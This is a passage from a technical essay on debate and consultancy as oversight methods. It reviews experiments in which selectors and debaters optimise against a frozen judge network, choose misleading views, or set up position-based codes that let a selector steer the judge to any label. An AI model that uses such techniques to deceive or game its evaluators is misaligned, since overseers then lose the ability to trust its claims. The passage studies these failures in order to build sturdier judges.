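Hase and colleagues wanted to explain the predictions of one particular model, so ROAR's solution of training another did not satisfy them. They also thought that the usual complaint about distribution shift missed the point, because if a model's confidence falls after someone hides a word, then hiding the word caused the fall, however strange the new input is. They objected instead that the size of the fall depends on things unrelated to the data, such as the random starting values of the model's weights. Suppose BERT is trained to rate the sentiment of single words, and someone then masks the word. The model still outputs a rating for the mask token, although nothing in the sentiment data determined what that rating should be.

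The same goes for a judge. On views far from its training, its verdict is partly an accident of how its training began.

Their remedy was to train the model on masked inputs too, doubling each training batch by adding a masked copy of every text with the same label. Each copy kept a random selection of 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words, with the percentage also chosen at random. This lowered accuracy on full texts by 0.7 points, averaged over six datasets, but raised accuracy on masked texts by up to 22.9 points. The method of hiding words also no longer made much difference. The largest remaining difference they report was 2.23 points, with 80% of the words hidden.

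They also ran searches that resemble what a debater does. One search looked for a few words that would keep the model as confident as possible in its original answer, and was usually limited to about 1,000 runs of the model. On SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, trying random selections of words on ordinary BERT turned up selections that left the model 1.5 points more confident, on average, than the full text did. After BERT was trained on masked texts, the best selections from the same search left it 15.4 points less confident than the full text did. On the other datasets, masked training changed this measure much less.

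Another search looked for deletions that would lower the model's confidence the most. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the best search method deleted between 5% and 50% of the passage and lowered ordinary BERT's confidence by 72.8 points on average. Training on masked texts reduced this drop to 47.8 points. Part of the remaining drop is legitimate, since the search can delete the sentence that answers the question. Hase and colleagues concluded that it is easier to push confidence to 0 or 1 when the masked inputs are off distribution. Their searches used the same kind of access to the model as a dishonest debater would, though they were not designed to establish a false answer.

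### An evaluator trained on random masks

The other repair keeps the original classifier and trains a separate network to evaluate selections of features. *Have We Learned to Explain?* calls this evaluator EVAL-X. For each training example, a coin flip decides whether each feature is visible, and the evaluator learns to predict the class from what remains. If *S* is the set of visible features, *x<sub>S</sub>* their values and *q* the evaluator's prediction, training maximises

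$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\;\mathbb{E}_{S \sim \text{coin flips}}\big[\log q(y \mid x_S)\big]$$

With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the best possible evaluator gives exactly *p*(*y* | *x<sub>S</sub>*), the true probability of each class given the visible features, for every set *S*. The proof takes three steps. First, with *D* features there are 2<sup>*D*</sup> possible sets, and fair coin flips make them all equally likely. Because the coins ignore the input, the objective is a plain average over sets:

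$$\frac{1}{2^D}\sum_{S}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\log q(y \mid x_S)\big]$$

Second, the evaluator can tell from the blanks which set it has received, so it can give a separate answer for each one. Improving its answers for one set need not worsen them for another, and each term can reach its own maximum. Third, each term splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log q(y \mid x_S)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(y \mid x_S)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x_S)\,\|\,q(\cdot \mid x_S)\big)\big]$$

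The evaluator does not affect the first part. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far *q* is from *p*. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are equal, so the maximum occurs when *q* equals *p* for every set.

*Have We Learned to Explain?* also reports a direct check of EVAL-X on artificial data with 11 features, few enough to train a separate model for each of the 2,048 possible feature sets. On features chosen by REAL-X, a selection method from the same paper, EVAL-X came close to these dedicated models. Its AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was 0.024 lower on one dataset and 0.003 lower on the other two.

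Checking every set of features is infeasible for images, but researchers still use one network for all sets as a shortcut. Zhang and Bates (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain*, used such a network to compare rules for choosing which features to reveal next. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, they also retrained a separate model for each set of features the rules selected, and the difference between the rules remained.

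The evaluator has the same objective as the random-mask judge, apart from a change of sign. Attribution researchers want the evaluator to infer nothing from which features were chosen, because a selector could otherwise use that choice to pass it the answer. A debate judge, however, needs to take the choice into account, as the ten-feature game showed. Random-mask training therefore removes the shift between whole and masked inputs, but not the shift from random masks to masks that someone chooses.

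### How much to hide during training

The proof assumes that training reaches the optimum, but for images, training cannot get close to the optimum on every kind of view. If a coin flip decides whether to show each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit, an average of 392 are visible, with a standard deviation of √(784 × ½ × ½) = 14. A view of six pixels is therefore (392 − 6)/14 = 27.6 standard deviations below the average. A random mask would show six pixels or fewer about once in 10<sup>221</sup> draws.

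The MNIST networks in *Have We Learned to Explain?* trained for 500 passes through 60,000 images, with one mask per image per pass, or 30 million masks in total. Even the sparsest mask almost certainly showed more than 300 pixels. A network trained this way still produces an answer when given six pixels, but it has to extrapolate from training inputs with at least fifty times as many.

Larger pieces make the gap smaller. If an image has 36 cells and a debate reveals four, coin flips will produce a four-cell view about once in 1.2 million draws.

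Some results for REAL-X suggest how much poor coverage can matter. REAL-X trains a selector to choose a few features from which a predictor can recover the true class. This predictor and EVAL-X both train only on coin-flip masks, so they would agree on every selection if both had reached the optimum. They nearly agreed on the three artificial datasets with 11 features, where the predictor's accuracy was 70.1%, 71.5% and 79.6%, and EVAL-X's was 68.6%, 71.2% and 79.3% on the same selections. On MNIST, the predictor reached 93.8% and EVAL-X only 86.7%.

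This seven-point gap plausibly arose because the selector found pixels that worked better on its own predictor than their content justified. With 11 features, each possible set appeared nearly 5,000 times in training, so the predictor had few errors to exploit. With 784 pixels, there are about 10<sup>236</sup> possible sets, and almost none appeared in training. This selector was meant to convey the truth, but a debater defending a false answer could exploit the same kind of errors.

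Ellinson, Mohasel Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, suspect that coin-flip masks hurt REAL-X when it selects very few features. In their tests, REAL-X predicted less accurately than their own method, and its accuracy fell quickly as a stronger penalty pushed the selector to show fewer features. Their main data are poorly suited to testing this explanation, because they have only 11 features, and 3.3% of coin-flip masks then show two or fewer. Over 500 passes through 10,000 examples, the predictor would see about 160,000 of these very sparse masks. REAL-X may have lost accuracy simply because the penalty made its selector drop features that the predictor needed.

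Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the conjecture. They added 89 irrelevant features, for a total of 100, of which only two to five matter. A coin-flip mask leaves about 50 of them visible, give or take 5. REAL-X was worse than their method at finding the relevant features on five of six datasets. Where only two features mattered, REAL-X scored 48 out of 100 and their method scored 90. These results fit the conjecture, but the extra features also make the task harder in other ways, and the two methods differ in more than their masks.

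Ellinson and colleagues' own method fills hidden features with values drawn at random from the data, so that the predictor cannot easily distinguish hidden features from visible ones. It does not use coin-flip masks. A debate judge could hardly use this method, because the judge has to distinguish genuine pieces of evidence from filled-in ones.

Varying the masking rate is a simpler remedy, and Hase and colleagues already did this in training, keeping anywhere from 5% to 50% of the words. The proof for EVAL-X weighted all sets equally, but in theory any weights would give the same optimum, as long as every set has some chance of appearing and the mask is chosen independently of the input. Whoever trains the judge can therefore put most of the weight on the kinds of views the judge will be given.

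Varying the number of visible pixels gives the judge far more training on sparse masks. Suppose training draws that number uniformly from 1 to 784, then picks that many pixels at random. Out of 30 million masks, about 38,000 will show exactly six pixels, whereas deciding each pixel by coin flip would produce none. If the judge only ever rules on six pixels, it makes more sense to train on six every time, as Irving and colleagues did. Varying the number is useful if the judge must also give verdicts partway through a debate, or if the debaters may decide how much to show.

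The masking rate does not determine which pixels appear together. There are about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> ways to pick six pixels out of 784, so 30 million six-pixel masks would include roughly one in ten million of them. The network can generalise between similar masks, so it does not need to train on every combination, and training could include random clusters and rectangles as well as scattered pixels. But random clusters are still a guess about what debaters will show, and a debater can test its choices on the trained judge.

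## How far debaters exploit a frozen judge in image experiments

Irving and colleagues always had two strong searchers compete over a frozen judge, but in the later image study, one agent could search alone. The agents in that study could test every possible view on the judge before choosing one, and the experimenters could weaken them in steps until they chose at random. The results show how the truth of an agent's answers changes as the agent gets better at exploiting the judge.

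### Images cut into 36 cells

The experimenters shrank each image and divided it into 36 cells. Each view applies a mask that keeps four cells and sets the rest to zero, so there are 58,905 possible masks. The judge is a small convolutional network that gives a probability for each of ten classes. The experimenters trained it on random views for ten passes through the training images, then froze it. If every image got a fresh mask on each pass, the MNIST judge saw 600,000 views, or about ten for each possible mask. Its training covered the possible masks far better than training on scattered pixels could, but it covered only a tiny share of the possible combinations of mask and image content.

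They used three collections of small images: MNIST, FashionMNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs of animals and vehicles). Each came in two versions, the original and a "whitened" one. Whitening removes the simplest differences between classes. For an image *x* of class *c*, it computes

$$x' = \Sigma_c^{-1/2}\,(x - \mu_c)$$

where μ<sub>*c*</sub> is the average image of that class and Σ<sub>*c*</sub> is the covariance matrix of its pixels, which records how they vary together. Afterwards every class has the same average image, and its pixels are uncorrelated and equally variable. A classifier that only adds up weighted pixel values then does no better than chance, so the judge has to use more complicated patterns.

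The whitening formula uses the true class of each image, including the test images, and probably adds new traces of the class to the picture. A network given whole FashionMNIST images classified 90.5% of the originals correctly and 97.0% of the whitened ones. The whitened sets are therefore better treated as different tasks than as harder versions of the originals.

Four baselines measure the judge's accuracy before any agent tries to persuade it. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

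| Dataset | One random view | Average over all views | View chosen by an oracle | Separate network, whole image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60.6 | 93.5 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| MNIST, whitened | 58.0 | 94.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| FashionMNIST | 66.7 | 79.4 | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 55.6 | 72.5 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.3 | 49.1 | 70.2 | 70.9 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 31.0 | 44.4 | 67.4 | 69.6 |

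The second column comes from running the judge on all 58,905 four-cell views of an image, averaging its probabilities and taking the top class. This is much more accurate than using a single view because the average draws on the whole image.

The oracle picks the view that makes the judge most confident in the class the whole-image network predicts. With four cells chosen this way, the judge does almost as well as that network, so good views exist for nearly every image the network gets right. The experimenters treat the difference between the first and third columns as a measure of how much good selection can improve the judge's performance.

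The same figures suggest that a selector can easily steer this judge. The whole-image network misclassifies 9.5% of FashionMNIST images, and the oracle argues for the network's answer even when it is wrong. The judge's accuracy on the oracle's views matches the network's to within 0.01 points. Most likely, the oracle leads the judge to the network's wrong answers about as reliably as to its right ones.

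### How the agents choose, and how hard they search

The consultant picks all four cells and chooses its own side, claiming whichever class it can get the judge to score highest. The judge sees the cells but not the claim. *Open consultancy* argues that letting an untrusted AI choose its side can work, as long as training makes its answers and justifications as convincing as possible. This produces true answers only if the most convincing case an agent can make is for the truth, and the image experiment measures how often that happens.

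In debate, the first debater claims a class and then shares the choice of cells with an opponent. In the two-turn version, the first debater picks two cells and the opponent picks the other two. In the four-turn version, they alternate single cells. The opponent has no class of its own to defend, unlike the liar in the 2018 game, and simply tries to lower the judge's probability for the claimed class. At full strength, both play perfectly. Before a two-turn game, the first debater works out the following value for every class *c* and claims the class with the highest one:

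$$\max_{a}\;\min_{b}\; p_\theta(c \mid x_{a \cup b})$$

Here *a* is one of 630 possible opening pairs of cells and *b* is one of 561 possible replies, so the two players can produce 353,430 different games on each image.

To weaken the agents, the experimenters turned them into quantilizers, an idea that Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016. A quantilizer ranks its options and picks at random from the top of the ranking, in this case from the best *k* options. With *k* = 1, it always takes the best option and optimizes against the judge as strongly as it can. With *k* = 58,905, a consultant shows a completely random view.

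A quantilizer is attractive because it limits how often rare options can turn up. A random choice shows any given view one time in 58,905, and a quantilizer shows it at most one time in *k*. If 589 of an image's views (1%) are misleading, a consultant with *k* = 5,890 will show one of them at most 10% of the time, even if all 589 are at the top of its ranking. When *k* is 589 or less, the limit gives no protection, because all *k* views the consultant chooses from could be misleading.

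This guarantee covers the view an agent shows, and the claim needs separate treatment. Picking the claimed class at random would only drag accuracy down towards chance, so the experimenters left that choice unrandomised. The consultant gives each class a score,

$$V_k(c) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{m \,\in\, T_k(c)} p_\theta(c \mid x_m)$$

where *T<sub>k</sub>*(*c*) is the set of *k* masks that make the judge most confident in *c*. It claims the class with the highest score and then shows one of that class's *k* masks at random.

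The formula makes it fairly clear how strong pressure can produce false claims. Suppose an image shows a 5. The judge gives 5 a probability of 60% on average and 99.8% on the best view for a 5. It gives 8 only 5% on average, but 99.9% on one unusual view. A consultant with *k* = 1 compares the best view for each digit and claims 8. As *k* grows, the unusual view counts for less, and the consultant soon claims 5.

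Weakening the debaters works the same way, with averages over a player's best *k* moves replacing the maximum and minimum. When *k* is at its largest, every cell is random, and the first agent in either protocol claims the class with the highest average over all views. Consultancy and debate therefore start from the same point, 93.5% for MNIST (second column of the baselines), and any difference between them appears as the pressure rises.

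### Selection accuracy under full pressure

Selection accuracy is the share of images on which the first agent's claim is true. It is the measure to watch if the judge serves only to train the agent, since the agent's answers are what people will later use. These are the percentages at the two ends of the range, with the drop calculated before rounding:

| Dataset | No pressure, either protocol | Consultancy, full pressure | Drop in consultancy | Two-turn debate, full pressure | Four-turn debate, full pressure |
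|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 93.5 | 90.4 | 3.1 | 95.3 | 95.3 |
| MNIST, whitened | 94.7 | 72.0 | 22.8 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| FashionMNIST | 79.4 | 72.6 | 6.8 | 79.5 | 79.6 |
| FashionMNIST, whitened | 72.5 | 50.6 | 21.9 | 73.3 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 49.1 | 40.9 | 8.2 | 47.8 | 47.8 |
| CIFAR-10, whitened | 44.4 | 31.5 | 12.8 | 40.3 | 40.3 |

Consultancy gets worse almost steadily on all six datasets as pressure increases, and a consultant's selection accuracy never rises more than 0.17 points above its starting point. Debate ends between 4.0 points below its starting point and 1.8 points above it. At full pressure, debate beats consultancy on every dataset, by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

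Experiments with language models have had similar results. Kenton and colleagues found that when agents could choose which answer to defend, judges accepted wrong answers less often in debate than in consultancy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training agents to win made judges more accurate in debate but not in consultancy.

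The consultant does much worse than the average over all views, but it does worse than a single random view on only one dataset, whitened FashionMNIST, where its claims are true 50.6% of the time and the judge is right on 55.6% of random views. On raw MNIST, the consultant still tells the truth nine times in ten, even though it has no interest in the truth and knows the judge's weaknesses perfectly. This fits the explanation in OpenAI's 2018 post that an image is more likely to contain convincing evidence for the truth than for a lie. The explanation fits the other five datasets much less well.

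On whitened FashionMNIST, the oracle could lead the judge to the right class on 96.8% of images. At least 46% of all images must therefore have one view that would lead the judge to the right class and another that would make it even more confident in a wrong one. A shortage of good evidence cannot explain the failures on those images, because the consultant could have shown the view that led to the right class but would have received a lower reward for it.

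Each accuracy comes from 10,000 test images, so its standard error is about 0.2 points when accuracy is near 95% and 0.5 points when it is near 50%. The drops in consultancy are far too large to be sampling noise. But the experimenters trained only one frozen judge for each dataset, and a judge with different random starting weights would have different weak spots. The size of the drop on any one dataset might change quite a bit with a new judge, but a drop on all six is unlikely to be due to chance.

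### True claims and wrong verdicts

Judge accuracy is how often the judge's top class is the true one. In consultancy at full pressure, this equals selection accuracy, because the agent claims the class that the judge will rank highest. The two differ in debate. On whitened MNIST, the first debater's claim is true in 93.3% of four-turn debates, but the judge's top class is true in only 75.8%.

This happens because the opponent attacks true claims as hard as false ones. It uses its half of the view to lower the judge's score for the claimed class, and because the claim is not part of the judge's input, the judge often scores a third class highest. The first debater can predict this and still identify which class will hold up best. A stronger opponent makes the claims more truthful but the judge's own answers worse, while a stronger first debater improves the judge's answers.

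At full pressure, the judge is still more accurate under debate than under consultancy on five datasets, by as much as 13.7 points on whitened FashionMNIST. On raw MNIST, consultancy is slightly ahead, at 90.4% compared with 88.8% and 89.9% for the two forms of debate. The experimenters note that the comparison disadvantages debate, because the opponent chooses two of only four cells, which leaves little room for helpful evidence. They suggest trying a game in which the first debater picks three cells and the opponent picks one.

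Anyone who plans to act on the outcome of such a debate should therefore decide beforehand whether to trust the first debater's claim or the judge's verdict. The claim is more reliable here, but it is this reliable only because the first debater searches the whole game tree without error. A debater that misjudges its opponent's replies could claim the wrong class more often, so these experiments show only how reliable the claim is under ideal play.

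### What the opponent contributes

The experimenters conclude that the opponent acts mainly as a regularizer, something that keeps an optimizer away from extreme solutions. A lone consultant can choose whichever of the 58,905 possible views best fools the judge. A first debater with a false claim needs an opening pair of cells that convinces the judge whichever of the 561 possible replies the opponent makes. A view that fools the judge only through four particular cells cannot supply such a pair. A true class usually has support all over the image, so a debater defending it can often find one.

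The results fit this account well. Debate helps most on the two datasets where consultancy falls furthest, and it ends up close to the average over all views, which is where an agent with no access to freakish views would be. Even when the experimenters picked the best level of pressure for debate on each dataset, it beat that average by only 2.9 points on whitened FashionMNIST, 1.9 on MNIST and less than one point on the other four. Some of that margin comes from choosing the best of many settings after seeing the test results. On CIFAR-10, debate stays more than 20 points below the whole-image network, short of the hope raised by Irving and colleagues' analogy with complexity theory that an opponent would let a weak judge settle questions beyond its reach. Debate also had no clear advantage over consultancy with the same study's trained judges, which the agents could no longer exploit so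 easily.

The judge gets between 33% and 69% of random views wrong, depending on the dataset, so misleading views are common. Only those that make it extremely confident in a false class, more confident than any view makes it in the true one, are rare. On whitened CIFAR-10, where the judge is wrong most often, debate recovers only about 9 of the 13 points that consultancy loses. So many different views may support false classes there that an opponent with two cells cannot remove all of that support.

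The protection may also depend less on the opponent's skill than the word "debate" suggests. The experimenters set the two players' strengths separately and found that a stronger opponent made the first debater's claims only slightly more truthful. The improvement appeared on all six datasets with two turns and on five with four turns. If a weak opponent already provides most of the benefit, much of it probably comes from the first debater no longer choosing half of what the judge sees, and randomly drawn cells would have the same effect. A direct test would compare three games at full pressure, with the last two cells chosen by the first debater, at random or by an opponent. The difference between the random game and the opponent game would measure the contribution of the opponent's choices.

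None of this counts against the complexity argument itself, since the frozen judge makes mistakes and treats every view as a random draw.

### Limiting the search

If the judge can't be changed, its owner can limit how hard the agents optimise against it. The selection accuracy results give little reason to let a consultant optimise at all. When it chooses its view completely at random, the truthfulness of its claims is within 0.17 points of the best result. At that setting the consultant only reports the judge's average judgment, which doesn't require a strong model.

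A consultant who selects evidence with moderate pressure makes the judge more accurate, because the judge sees clearer evidence than it would by chance. On five of the six datasets, accuracy peaks most of the way towards full pressure and then falls. On whitened MNIST, the judge is right 58.0% of the time on random views, 79.5% at the best level of pressure and 72.0% at full pressure. On whitened FashionMNIST, the figures are 55.6%, 63.2% and 50.6%. On raw MNIST, accuracy keeps rising up to full pressure. At its best setting, consultancy gives a more accurate judge than debate does on four of the six datasets, and where debate is ahead, it leads by at most 1.2 points.

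The experimenters found the best setting by comparing the judge's answers with the true classes, which an overseer who needs debate will not have. The overseer can see how confident the judge is, but this is a misleading guide to the best setting because *V<sub>k</sub>* is an average over the *k* most convincing views. It can only rise or stay level as *k* shrinks, even when the judge is getting worse.

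Strong pressure also takes little search. An agent that tries 300 random views and shows the most convincing one will, on average, show about the 196th best of the 58,905. A limit on search would have to be very strict to keep the pressure low, and a debater that is itself a trained network has no *k* to set.

The weakened agents in this experiment are unrealistic in another way. A quantilizing debater picks its moves partly at random, but it knows exactly how likely every later move is, including its own mistakes, and it always claims the best class given that knowledge. A real debater of limited ability would have only a rough idea of what convinces the judge and would sometimes be wrong. The experimenters chose quantilizers because they seemed more principled than cutting a search short, but say they have proved nothing about quantilizers in this setting.

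### Averaging over random views

The other way to use a frozen judge is to drop the agents and average the judge's output over many random views. This outperforms full-pressure consultancy on all six datasets and roughly equals debate. It also avoids a mismatch in how evidence is selected, because the judge was trained on random views.

Averaging over a small sample of views is almost as accurate as averaging over all 58,905, according to a follow-up with slightly different judge networks. On whitened FashionMNIST, accuracy was 51.4% with one random view, 64.4% with 256 and 64.6% with the full set. On CIFAR-10, it was 37.4% with one view, 45.8% with 144 and 46.1% with all of them. A network can judge a few hundred views in a moment. With human judges, the same method would require hundreds of separate judgements on every question, each by someone who had not seen the other views.

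Averaging removes errors that differ from view to view, but not those that most views share. It works on these images because a few random cells usually give some information about the class and, on average, favour the correct one. The experimenters doubt that this is typical, giving the example of random lines from a book, which will rarely help to answer a specific question about it. People who read such lines might even lean towards the same wrong answer.

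Averaging a judge's answers over random views could fail badly on the stories in Michael and colleagues' debates. Four random quotations, each as long as a debater's limit for one turn, would cover 3.6% of an average story. Suppose an honest debater could settle a two-way question by quoting one short passage. A judge who sees the passage gives the right answer a probability of 95%, and one who doesn't gives it 45%. If about 3.6% of random views contain the passage, the average probability of the right answer is 0.036 × 95% + 0.964 × 45%, or about 47%. The averaged judge therefore picks the wrong answer, and averaging over more random views only makes that more certain.

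The images in this study are therefore close to the best case for averaging and poorly suited to showing the benefits of chosen evidence. That debate did not beat the average here is weak evidence about questions on which a random view is nearly worthless. On such questions, though, a judge trained on random views would also have learned very little, and it would first see really informative evidence when a debater selected it.

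## Retraining on chosen views, with and without an adversary

The obvious way to fix a judge trained on random views is to retrain it on views chosen by a selector. This works in the ten-feature game because a judge that sees enough of the debater's choices, along with the true classes, learns how far to discount three 1s. But the result depends on the selector, and training with a cooperative selector can leave the judge easier to deceive than before.

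### How a helpful selector and a judge settle on a code

L2X, an attribution method, trains a selector and a judge together. The selector receives the whole input and picks a fixed number of features, the judge predicts the class from those features, and training rewards both for correct predictions. *Have We Learned to Explain?* reports that when the selector could show only one pixel of each MNIST digit, the judge was right 96.0% of the time. Irving and colleagues' judge was right 59.4% of the time with six random pixels. A single pixel's value holds far too little information to identify a digit, so the selector must have classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position, which required only ten of the 784 available positions.

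A lemma in the same paper shows that such a code is the best strategy the pair can find. Suppose an input has *D* features and fully determines which of *K* classes is right, *K* is no larger than *D*, and training penalises the selector for each extra feature it shows. At the optimum, the selector never shows more than one feature. In the proof, the selector classifies the input and shows feature 1 for class 1, feature 2 for class 2 and so on, whatever the values of those features, and the judge infers the class from the feature's number. The judge's predictions are perfect, so showing more features could only add to the penalty. If the input leaves the class uncertain, the selector can show a different set of features for each level of uncertainty.

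A selector can also encode just one step of the reasoning. In another example from the paper, a blood test for troponin, a marker of heart damage, determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray better predicts a patient's risk of dying. A selector can read the blood test and show only the scan or only the X-ray. The judge infers the blood result from which image it receives, but someone who checks the evidence never sees the blood result that determines how to interpret it.

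The main harm to oversight is that a judge that has learned a code leaves the decision to the selector. Every MNIST image has a pixel in the position that means 8, so a selector could get the judge to label any 3 as an 8. The judge's 96% accuracy measures how often the selector signaled the correct digit in training, and it doesn't predict how the judge would perform with a selector that signals the wrong one.

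Zhmoginov, Fischer and Sandler (2019), in *Information-Bottleneck Approach to Salient Region Discovery*, built an example in which the code is easy to see. They took the MNIST digits 0 to 4 and added four solid rectangles, or "anchors", to every image. They trained a selector to show as little of the image as possible while still letting a classifier identify the digit. The selector often showed anchors and no part of the digit, and the classifier was right about 99% of the time. When they also revealed a randomly placed rectangular region of each image, the classifier's accuracy fell to about 33% for some digits.

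Accuracy fell partly because the classifier had never seen views with an extra rectangle. After more training on such views, its accuracy on the worst digit rose to 70.3%, but the selector was still showing anchors. When Zhmoginov and colleagues revealed random rectangles from the start of training, the selector switched to showing mostly the digits themselves, and accuracy stayed above 93% for every digit. The random rectangles seem to have disrupted the code. The equivalent in a debate would be to reveal a few random cells along with those the debaters choose, though a code with enough redundancy might survive that.

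ROAR also retrains on masks that depend on the image, so its networks can learn codes too. If an attribution method blanks different regions for different classes, the retrained network can read the class from the shape of the blanks. Hooker and colleagues blanked the highest-ranked pixels, so this leak would keep accuracy high and make a good ranking look bad, but when researchers keep the selected pixels and blank the rest, it makes a bad selector look good. Qin, Amariucai and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method*, give the example of VIBI, whose retrained predictor reached 72% accuracy from a single pixel in an irrelevant part of the image. One proposed remedy disguises the mask's shape by filling the blanks with averages of neighbouring pixels, but Qin and colleagues note that this fails when very few pixels are visible.

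*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines encoding by the predictive power a selection has beyond the values it shows. In the formula for chosen evidence, this extra power comes from the second factor, the probability of choosing a mask given the class. A judge trained on random masks ignores that factor, so it cannot learn a code based on position. But a selector that knows the answer can still pass it on by picking words that usually go with it, much as the debater who always finds three 1s does. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) did this with film reviews, choosing words by how strongly they were associated with the label a model had predicted. With ten words per review, EVAL-X, the random-mask evaluator, reached 83.7% accuracy, above the cutoff meant to expose encoding.

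### Adding a hostile selector

A code between a selector and a judge stops working once an opposing selector can send it too. Chang, Zhang and colleagues used this idea in *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019) to train a judge of short extracts from reviews. For each class, such as positive reviews, they trained one selector to pick words from reviews in that class and another to pick words from negative reviews. Both selectors try to convince the judge that their words came from a positive review, and the judge learns to tell which words did.

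Suppose the helpful selector always shows a comma when a review is positive. Nearly every negative review contains a comma too, so the hostile selector can copy this signal, and the judge can do little better than 50%. Now suppose the word "excellent" appears in 40% of positive reviews and 5% of negative ones. If both selectors show the word whenever it appears, and the classes are equally common, the odds that a review shown with it is positive are 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. The helpful selector therefore does best with words that rarely appear in the other class.

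Chang and colleagues prove this for a simplified case in which words occur independently within each class and the selectors choose each word independently. In that case, the best hostile selector shows each word as often as the helpful selector does, or as often as the word appears in the hostile selector's own reviews, whichever is less. Real text breaks both assumptions, because the meaning of "good" depends on whether "not" comes before it.

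They also showed the extracts to people and warned them that some were meant to trick them. For reviews of hotel cleanliness, the hostile selector's extracts led readers to the wrong sentiment 69% of the time, though these extracts were often about something other than cleanliness. The selector had trained only against a network, so at least some views that mislead a network also mislead people.

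*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to a single judge for all classes. The players' names come from a type of interactive proof in complexity theory. Merlin and Morgana both see the whole input and its true class. Merlin chooses a view to lead the judge, Arthur, to the right class, and Morgana chooses one to lead him to a wrong class. Arthur sees one view at a time and does not know who sent it. He can name a class or answer "Don't know".

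Their example uses pictures of boats and islands, with sea and sky equally common in both classes. Merlin could show the sea for boats and the sky for islands, and Arthur would soon learn this code. Morgana could then show him the sky in a picture of a boat, and he would call it an island. Arthur's best response is to answer "Don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin can no longer convince him with either, so he has to show something that Morgana cannot find in the other class, such as the boat.

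Write *x<sub>m</sub>* for Merlin's view, *x<sub>m̂</sub>* for Morgana's, *y* for the true class, *q* for the probabilities Arthur assigns, and 0 for "Don't know". Training minimises

$$L = (1-\gamma)\,\big[-\log q(y \mid x_m)\big] \;+\; \gamma\,\big[-\log\big(q(y \mid x_{\hat m}) + q(0 \mid x_{\hat m})\big)\big]$$

Arthur has to name the right class when given Merlin's view, but he can also decline to answer when given Morgana's. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much being fooled counts compared with missing a true case.

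The loss determines how much evidence Arthur needs. If Merlin shows a view only on inputs of class A, Morgana shows it only on inputs of class B, and Merlin shows it *w* times as often as Morgana, the loss is lowest when Arthur's odds on A are *w*(1 − γ)/γ. With γ = 0.75, Arthur favours A only if Merlin shows the view more than three times as often as Morgana. If both can show the view equally often, Arthur gives A a probability of 25% at the same γ, so he will usually decline the view.

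In each round of training, Merlin and Morgana pick at most *k* pixels from every image in a batch, and Arthur's weights change to reduce *L* on both sets of views. If the selectors are networks, Merlin's weights then change to lower the first term and Morgana's to raise the second. If they are search algorithms, they run a new search for each image. After a full pass through the images, Arthur also trains on the same images unmasked. Every step requires the true class, so the method cannot directly train a judge for questions that nobody can answer.

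### What declining to answer costs

Completeness is how often Merlin leads the trained judge, Arthur, to the right class, and soundness is how often Morgana fails to lead him to a wrong one. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which uses the same game with human-readable concepts in place of pixels, also counts a refusal to answer as a success for soundness. A judge that always answers "Don't know" is therefore perfectly sound but has zero completeness, and neither rate means much without the other.

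Wäldchen and colleagues saw a partial version of this failure. With very small masks, Arthur tended to give up on one of two digits and keep completeness high on the other. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a similar problem in a language model trained to decline when its evidence is insufficient. The model became too strict and declined even when the evidence was sufficient but untidy. Adding irrelevant documents to some of the sufficient evidence during training made it answer more often when it should. The same training might help a debate judge, since much of what it sees comes from the side that is wrong.

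Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, got a similar effect without a "Don't know" answer. They trained a selector and a judge together on beer and hotel reviews, and added an attacker that picks words to make the judge give the wrong class. They trained the judge to give every class the same probability when shown the attacker's words. They wanted to prevent failures such as one where a selector trained without an attacker picked only a full stop as evidence that a review of a beer's appearance was positive.

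An attacker can also pick real evidence, such as a sincere complaint in a positive review, and training then lowers the judge's confidence in that kind of evidence. Liu and colleagues put a limit on this loss of confidence. Suppose positive and negative reviews are equally common, and praise appears at least as often in the positive ones. In the worst case, the judge receives the same praise equally often from the selector, with a target of 100% positive, and from the attacker, with a target of 50%. Its best answer is the average, 75%, which still classifies praise as positive.

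Adding the attacker brought the selected words closer to the ones human annotators marked in all nine comparisons on beer reviews and all three on hotel reviews. On reviews of hotel service, the F1 score, which measures this overlap, rose from 33.5 to 47.1. The judge's accuracy barely changed, from 97.5% to 97.0%, so a reader could not tell from accuracy alone that the original evidence was worse. Liu and colleagues used one random seed for all the text experiments, but the improvement was consistent.

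Liu and colleagues also report a more striking result, but it is weaker evidence. A judge trained on a random 10% of each text reached about 95% accuracy on its training set, while a judge trained on full texts got only about 58% on the same fragments. Liu and colleagues conclude that the fragments contain little sentiment and that the first judge relied on meaningless patterns. But the fragments were off distribution for the full-text judge, so 58% probably understates what they contain. The judge trained on fragments did much worse on new texts, which suggests that it had memorised the training set. The attacks are a better test. Without the extra training, the attacker could usually flip the judge's answer. With it, the attacker succeeded about half the time, about as often as if the judge were guessing between two classes.

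### What the Merlin-Arthur bound guarantees

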